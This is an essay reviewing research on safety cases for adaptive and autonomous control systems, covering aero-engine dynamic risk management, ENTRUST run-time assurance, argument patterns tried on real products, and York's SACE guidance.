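By 2009 the York researchers were criticising their own use of fixed limits. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues pointed out that SCANN's limits suit a single set of operating conditions and may become invalid as soon as something unexpected happens. They also found such limits impractical to derive for controllers with several inputs. If an analyst divided each input into ten ranges, a controller with four inputs would have 10,000 cases to consider. An engine's controllers also affect each other, so engineers cannot set limits for the fuel flow without considering the guide vanes and the exhaust nozzle.

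Their main example is engine surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can cut thrust or destroy the engine. The surge margin measures how far the engine is from surge. In expected conditions, the margin must be at least 6.6% in both the low-pressure and high-pressure compressors. If the aircraft needs full thrust to avoid a collision, the required margin falls to 1%, and the limit on turbine blade temperature rises from 813°C to 1,730°C. It makes sense to risk the engine to avoid the collision, but a controller with a fixed limit of 6.6% could not take that risk. These figures are examples, not settled limits, since elsewhere in the paper the margin for the same emergency is 0.5%.

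Kurd and colleagues proposed that the system should revise its own limits in flight, which they called dynamic risk management. They divide the safety argument for this into five sub-goals:

- The system can determine the risk from each known hazard, both now and in the near future.
- It can find a controller configuration that reduces the risk without adding unnecessary new ones.
- It can find this configuration in the time available.
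- The controllers comply with the new configuration, and the change itself is safe.
- The adaptive system is valid for the conditions in which it is operating.

In the collision example, the system would first rank the collision as a greater danger than overheating and produce a "safety policy" that calls for maximum thrust and permits a smaller surge margin. A search program would then look for suitable fuzzy rules for all the controllers at once, starting from stored solutions to similar emergencies to save time. A detailed engine model would predict the effect of each candidate, and the system would reject those with unacceptable risks. Finally, a smoothing function would introduce the new rules gradually, because a sudden change could, for example, move the exhaust nozzle too fast.

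This would remove the fixed limits, but the safety case would then depend heavily on the engine model. The model has to be fast and stay accurate as the engine wears or breaks. Kurd and colleagues suggest using machine learning to keep it up to date, so the safety argument for one learning component would partly depend on another. Unwanted switching also becomes a problem again, because if a faulty sensor falsely indicated an imminent collision, the system could push a healthy engine close to surge.

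The proposal also covers only known hazards, because its safety argument requires a list of them that is intended to be complete. Kurd and colleagues distinguish "unexpected" conditions, which analysts can foresee but which should not occur, from "unknown" ones, which nobody has thought of. Severely overheated turbine blades are unexpected, for example, because regular maintenance should prevent them. Kurd and colleagues suggest that the system could store solutions to unknown conditions as it met them, but this would not show that its first response to such a condition was safe.

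They used a simulated Rolls-Royce engine to illustrate how a system could accept or reject candidate solutions, but did not demonstrate the complete process. They still had to show how to assure the automatic generation of safety policies and the accuracy of the engine model.

### Completing the safety case at run time

Rushby suggested in *Certifying for the Unexpected* (2008) that if adaptive systems move part of their design to run time, part of the assurance case should perhaps move too. An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case but can also cover other requirements, such as reliability. In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), Radu Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, including Kelly, developed ENTRUST, a method for moving part of the assurance case to run time. Calinescu had also worked on the 2009 engine paper.

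Before the system enters service, engineers use a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach, to prove, for example, that the controller cannot get stuck and will enter a failsafe mode when necessary. These results fill in part of a GSN argument, and the engineers leave placeholders for whatever depends on later conditions. When conditions change during operation, a second model checker calculates how well each available configuration would perform. The system switches to the configuration that meets the requirements and uses the fewest resources, and the results of the calculation fill the placeholders. The system also stores each version of the argument so that auditors can inspect it or a human supervisor can approve a major change.

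One case study was a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. It had to take at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors over that distance. If it could not find a suitable configuration within two seconds, it had to stop. When one sensor slowed from four measurements a second to one, the vehicle compared 147 combinations of sensors and speeds, replaced that sensor with another and sped up from 2.8 to 3.2 metres per second. If it had kept its original configuration, it would have taken only 13 measurements every 10 metres. When two sensors degraded together, it used the third alone and slowed to 2.1 metres per second.

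The other was a prototype currency trading system that chose between two providers for each of six services. It had to complete at least 90% of its transactions and keep the total response time to five seconds or less. If it could not meet both requirements, it had to skip the trade. Calinescu and colleagues report that the controller made the right choice after every simulated change in both studies. The run-time checks took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than two seconds for the trading system. But the checking time grows exponentially with the size of the system, which limits the current version to a few hundred configurations.

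ENTRUST goes further than the 2009 proposal because its developers built and tested the whole process, but it solves an easier problem. It selects from a defined set of configurations, using models whose structure engineers wrote in advance, and Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements and the underlying system are correct. They leave low-level, real-time control outside the method, although an aircraft that had lost part of a wing would need that control to stay level. Both of their systems could also fail safely by doing nothing, whereas the damaged aircraft could not stop and wait two seconds for a new configuration.

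## Arguing the safety of autonomous systems, and testing whether patterns help

An adaptive flight controller has to keep an aircraft flying. An autonomous aircraft must also decide where to fly and what to avoid, without a person directly controlling it. It may do this with fixed software, so a system can be autonomous without being adaptive. But its designers have a similar problem, because they cannot foresee every situation in which it will have to decide.

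Defence Standard 00-56 required a safety case for autonomous systems, but in 2008 there was no guidance on how to structure one. *Structuring Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, 2008) reviewed several plausible structures, including arguments from human equivalence, levels of autonomy, and American safety guidance.

### Three ways to structure the argument

A team that argues from human equivalence claims that the system is as safe as the person it replaces. The public already accepts the risks of human pilots and drivers, so the team does not have to decide from scratch how safe is safe enough. It can also take requirements from existing rules written for people, such as the Highway Code.

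This is difficult because nobody has a full description of what people do. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009), in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, reject the common view that operators merely follow procedures, because real procedures take a good deal of interpretation and judgement. For example, a pilot told to land at the nearest suitable airfield has to judge which airfields are suitable given the weather and the aircraft's fault. A machine could comply with every written rule and still lack that judgement. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, add that autonomous decisions could create hazards that an equivalent human-controlled system does not have. A list of typical human errors would not reveal these hazards.

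Another option is to start from a scale that grades systems by how much they do without human help. The team finds the system's level and derives the capabilities it needs, which gives them a list of requirements early in the project. For example, a person steering a vehicle remotely can look out for obstacles, but a vehicle that plans its own route must detect them itself. However, a tractor in an empty field and a delivery robot on a crowded pavement might have the same level of autonomy but need very different safety measures. Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018), in *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, later said that solutions for a whole level of autonomy are rarely practical until engineers have solved many specific cases.

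The American guidance was the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). The York authors tried to derive an explicit argument for why a system that followed the guide would be safe. A military customer would probably find such an argument familiar, but it can only be as good as the guide's advice. In 2018, Alexander and colleagues cited the guide as an example of guidance that spends many words on established safety practice instead of the problems specific to autonomy. They also conceded that the original criticism, by Alexander, Kelly and Herbert, had assumed, probably incorrectly, that the guide was for safety engineers.

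Alexander and colleagues used this comparison to produce an initial recommended approach. They also concluded that much of the published advice on the subject was "either of very low value or potentially dangerous".

Their 2009 paper describes a practical way to keep some of the benefit of human equivalence. Engineers treat the machine and one responsible operator as a single "Combined Autonomous System" and analyse it in the scenarios they expect. From outside, this combination is no different from a manned aircraft, so it can have the same top-level requirements, and the machine alone does not have to match a person.

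But the operator must then be able to do the job. Alexander and colleagues compare the supervisor of an unmanned aircraft to the operator of a nuclear or chemical plant, who struggles to stay alert during long quiet periods and then has to intervene without enough recent practice. They also warn that naming one responsible operator encourages people to blame that person alone for an accident.

They describe another mistake, counting the same safety benefit twice. An unmanned aircraft has no crew at risk, so its designers could accept, say, a less reliable engine and still stay within a fixed limit on deaths. The designers cannot then use the absence of a crew again to justify less rigorous development. The benefit may be small anyway if the aircraft flies over a city, and people still have to work with it on the ground. A British Army officer died in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a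 crashed unmanned aircraft.

### Arguments that fail

By 2018 Alexander was writing on behalf of a working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers, with Rob Ashmore of the government's defence laboratory and Andrew Banks of the engineering firm Frazer-Nash. Companies were testing self-driving cars on public roads, and Alexander and his colleagues described several popular arguments for the safety of such systems that they considered invalid or easy to overrate.

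The most prominent was that self-driving cars could demonstrate their safety by accumulating enough miles. By the same calculation as for the simulated flights, a manufacturer would need to drive its cars about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that they caused fewer than one per 100 million miles. But these miles are evidence about the whole car, not any particular part of its design. If the manufacturer changes the software, Alexander and colleagues say, all of this evidence becomes invalid. Most of the miles would also be uneventful, while the cases that matter are emergencies.

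Discarding all the evidence after a trivial change may be too strict. But to keep any of it, the manufacturer would have to argue that the change could not affect safety, and the miles driven don't support that argument. The problem is worse for a controller that learns in service, because every adjustment changes the system.

Another argument was that a system is trustworthy if it can explain its decisions. Explanations help developers and accident investigators, but nobody could inspect enough of them to be confident about the system's overall behaviour.

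Some people also suggested assuring a machine the way we assure a human driver or a guide dog, through training and examinations. A driving test is short because the examiner can rely on how people generalise. Someone who stops at one stop sign will stop at another that has a sticker on it. Neural networks generalise differently, and researchers have misled them with small changes to an image that would not have fooled a person, so a machine would, at the least, need a very different test.

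Alexander and colleagues were more pessimistic about learning in service than the York report of 2007. They sorted problems by difficulty, and placed the validation of networks that finish learning before entering service among those that nobody clearly knew how to solve. They thought that statistical tests would need too much data, and that engineers would need analysis methods such as the one Kurd had developed for a restricted class of networks. Harmful learning during operation went in the hardest category, for problems that there was reason to believe had no solution. A conventional monitor might help, but it would be difficult to give the system enough freedom to be useful and still guarantee its behaviour.

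Kelly returned to AI software in the same year with a paper on Bayesian networks, *Safety-Critical Software and Safety-Critical Artificial Intelligence*. Douthwaite and Kelly (2018) explain that people often build these networks from both operational data and subjective expert knowledge, and that a network's structure and numbers both affect how the software behaves. For instance, a program might do its arithmetic correctly but still get the chance of a cracked engine blade wrong, because an expert guessed badly how often cracks cause vibration. The learnt rules in a neural network present the same difficulty.

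Douthwaite and Kelly responded with a set of "viewpoints", ways of describing a system that combine the concerns of AI practitioners and software safety engineers. They thought the approach was broadly applicable to other AI techniques, and found several inadequacies in existing software assurance. So Kelly still thought the usual methods were insufficient for AI more than ten years after the first work on neural networks.

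### Two trials of software patterns

The York group later tried a catalogue of general software patterns on two real products. In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (2011), Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, including Alexander and Kelly, assessed whether the patterns were easy for development teams to apply, flexible enough for any safety-critical software, focused on how software contributes to hazards, and helpful for judging whether an argument is sufficient.

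The patterns follow the design from the overall software system down to the source code. At each level, the developers must show that:

- the software meets its safety requirements;
- those requirements suit this level of the design and correspond to the ones above;
- the design at this level has not introduced hazardous errors;
- they have worked out what could go wrong at this level and how to deal with it.

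One product was the Wildcat, a prototype vehicle from BAE Systems that could drive itself off-road along a route marked by GPS. When it lost the signal, it estimated its position from motion sensors, and the error in that estimate could keep growing. In a long tunnel, it might therefore hit an object that it had already detected and planned to avoid.

The researchers' safety requirement was that the vehicle should keep to its last good path until the GPS signal returned. This didn't specify what the software might do wrong. To use the patterns, they had to state that the software might fail to plan a safe path without GPS. They could then break the problem into more specific requirements. One was that the software must stop the vehicle after 30 seconds without a signal, but this was also risky because a military vehicle that stops in a tunnel may be captured.

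The other product was an aircraft avionics system. Its main software sent every critical command to a separate safety monitor, which blocked any command that would violate a defined safety property. The developers planned to test the whole system, its modules and the small units within them, and to run an automated analysis of the source code.

The patterns revealed a gap in this plan. The unit tests would show that each unit matched its design, but not that the design correctly captured the safety properties, so the software could have passed every test and still allowed a dangerous command. The developers had also looked for new failure modes in the overall architecture but not at the other levels. It was still early enough in the project to correct both problems cheaply. They also said that much of their effort went into general quality work rather than the specific ways the software could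 contribute to a hazard.

Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the patterns met all four criteria. That conclusion is generous, because they were evaluating their own patterns, did not score the results, and had no comparison with a team that worked without them. The Wildcat argument covered one aspect of one hazard and stopped at the point where a real safety case would present its evidence. Its writers had never used the patterns before, which made it a fair test of ease of use, but they were researchers, not a development team. The study also called for clearer instructions. It does show that the patterns helped people find gaps in two real projects, but it did not test the patterns for adaptive systems.

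In Norway, Hauge and Stølen drew on the York work in proposing a pattern language for adaptive control software, in which patterns for requirements, designs and safety cases refer to each other. Their format requires the writer to state the conditions under which the software may adapt, the conditions that must hold afterwards, and why the change from one to the other is safe.

In their "Trusted Backup" design, an adaptive and a conventional controller run in parallel. A switch gives control to the adaptive one only while a monitor detects no anomalies and the system is in a state where the adaptive controller cannot cause harm. This makes the safety argument much easier, but it would not save York's damaged aircraft, which needs adaptation just when the conventional controller can no longer control it.

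In *SaCS*, Hauge (2014) developed the language into a method for safety-critical control systems in general, and tried it on early designs for a nuclear plant control system and a railway interlocking system, which prevents conflicting train movements. The results suggest that the patterns help engineers produce a design and an outline safety case, but do not show that the finished systems would be safer.

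### How good is the evidence for safety cases?

Evidence is weak for safety cases in general, not just those for adaptive systems, as Ibrahim Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, all from York, admit in *Safety Cases* (2021). The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. They describe reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully as "little more than detailed anecdotes". They also found very few reports of patterns being reused, particularly between organisations, mainly because few people publish their experiences.

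Critics have also argued that safety cases may do harm, for example through confirmation bias, since a person asked to argue that a system is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. They add that the money might be better spent elsewhere, such as on detailed standards for each industry. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take these objections seriously, but point out that most other safety methods lack good evidence too, so safety cases should be compared with the alternatives.

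They propose that researchers write down each step by which a safety case is supposed to improve safety, then compare this theory with rival theories. In their example, a developer of aircraft software could produce a safety case in GSN, a detailed log of hazards, or the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to see which of these most improved the engineers' understanding of how software failures lead to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation.

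The intermediate step is important because serious failures are rare. Suppose a fleet would have an average of two serious failures in five years and a safety case halves this number. If the failures are independent, a fleet with the safety case would still have at least as many as one without it about 39% of the time. Researchers would therefore learn very little from comparing two fleets, but they could find out much sooner whether the engineers had understood the hazards better.

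Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also expect the benefit to depend on the system. They hypothesise that a more rigorous argument has little effect for conventional aircraft brakes, but reduces safety events for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. Even there, too much formality might be counterproductive, because mathematical notation can make communication harder and hide uncertainties that are hard to formalise. If they are right, safety cases would be most useful for novel systems like those in the York work. They acknowledge that a full study would be expensive, and think observational case studies in companies are more feasible.

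### York's current guidance

York has continued to publish patterns. In July 2026, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, including McDermid and Habli, published the latest version of York's guidance for autonomous systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. It mainly changes the part on verification. The first full version came out in 2022.

Its top-level pattern shows how the argument has changed since 2007. The main claim, G0, is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and the pattern divides this into two goals:

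- G1: the system is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context.
- G7: it remains sufficiently safe outside that context.

The operating context consists of a model of the environment, the tasks the system may perform autonomously, and the scenarios in which it will perform them. To support G1, the team identifies the hazardous scenarios, specifies how the system must handle them, and shows that the design meets this specification. The team must separately argue that its description of the context and its list of hazardous scenarios are good enough.

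The three regions in the 2007 patterns had no exact boundaries, but under SACE the team would have to decide whether the operating context includes a damaged wing. If it does, the team must identify the hazardous scenarios that damage could cause, much like the earlier problem of choosing damage hypotheses. If it doesn't, G7 applies, and the team must show that the aircraft can detect that it has left its operating context, handle the transition, and follow a strategy that minimises risk. Under RC1, a controller had to be safe in only some of the conditions in which a conventional one would fail.

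Hawkins and colleagues are also more cautious about comparisons with conventional systems. People may not tolerate the same risk from an autonomous system as from an equivalent one under human control, so showing that the two are equally safe may not be enough. This is a problem for RC1 as well as for arguments from human equivalence. But SACE assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, and does not provide a replacement standard.

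### Changes after deployment

The main claim in SACE covers the system's entire operational life, but the guidance covers only work done before deployment. A companion guide deals with components that use machine learning. Stopping at deployment is reasonable for a fixed system, but if a controller keeps learning, evidence from before deployment covers only an earlier version of it, unless engineers have also shown that every version it could learn is safe, as Kurd and Kelly tried to do with SCANN.

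Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), also at York, address part of the gap in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*. They analyse the safety argument to work out what to monitor in operation. For example, if the argument depends on a camera detecting pedestrians at 50 metres, the operator needs to know when fog has made this impossible. Rushby had similarly suggested monitoring the assumptions in a safety case. Such monitoring would help when the environment changes, but a controller that changes itself could invalidate the argument even if every assumption about the environment still held.

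Learning in flight has therefore, unsurprisingly, made little visible progress towards approval. The roboticist Alan Winfield (2017), in *Part 1*, wrote that aircraft autopilots do not learn for the very good reason that existing methods of assurance assume a certified system will never change. Some safety case material for unmanned aircraft is public, including NASA's published fragment of a preliminary safety case for the Swift Unmanned Aircraft System, but that fragment is not an accepted safety case and sets no precedent for a controller that learns in flight. Few complete safety cases are public, so a regulator or a military customer could have accepted one for such a controller without other engineers being able to learn from it.
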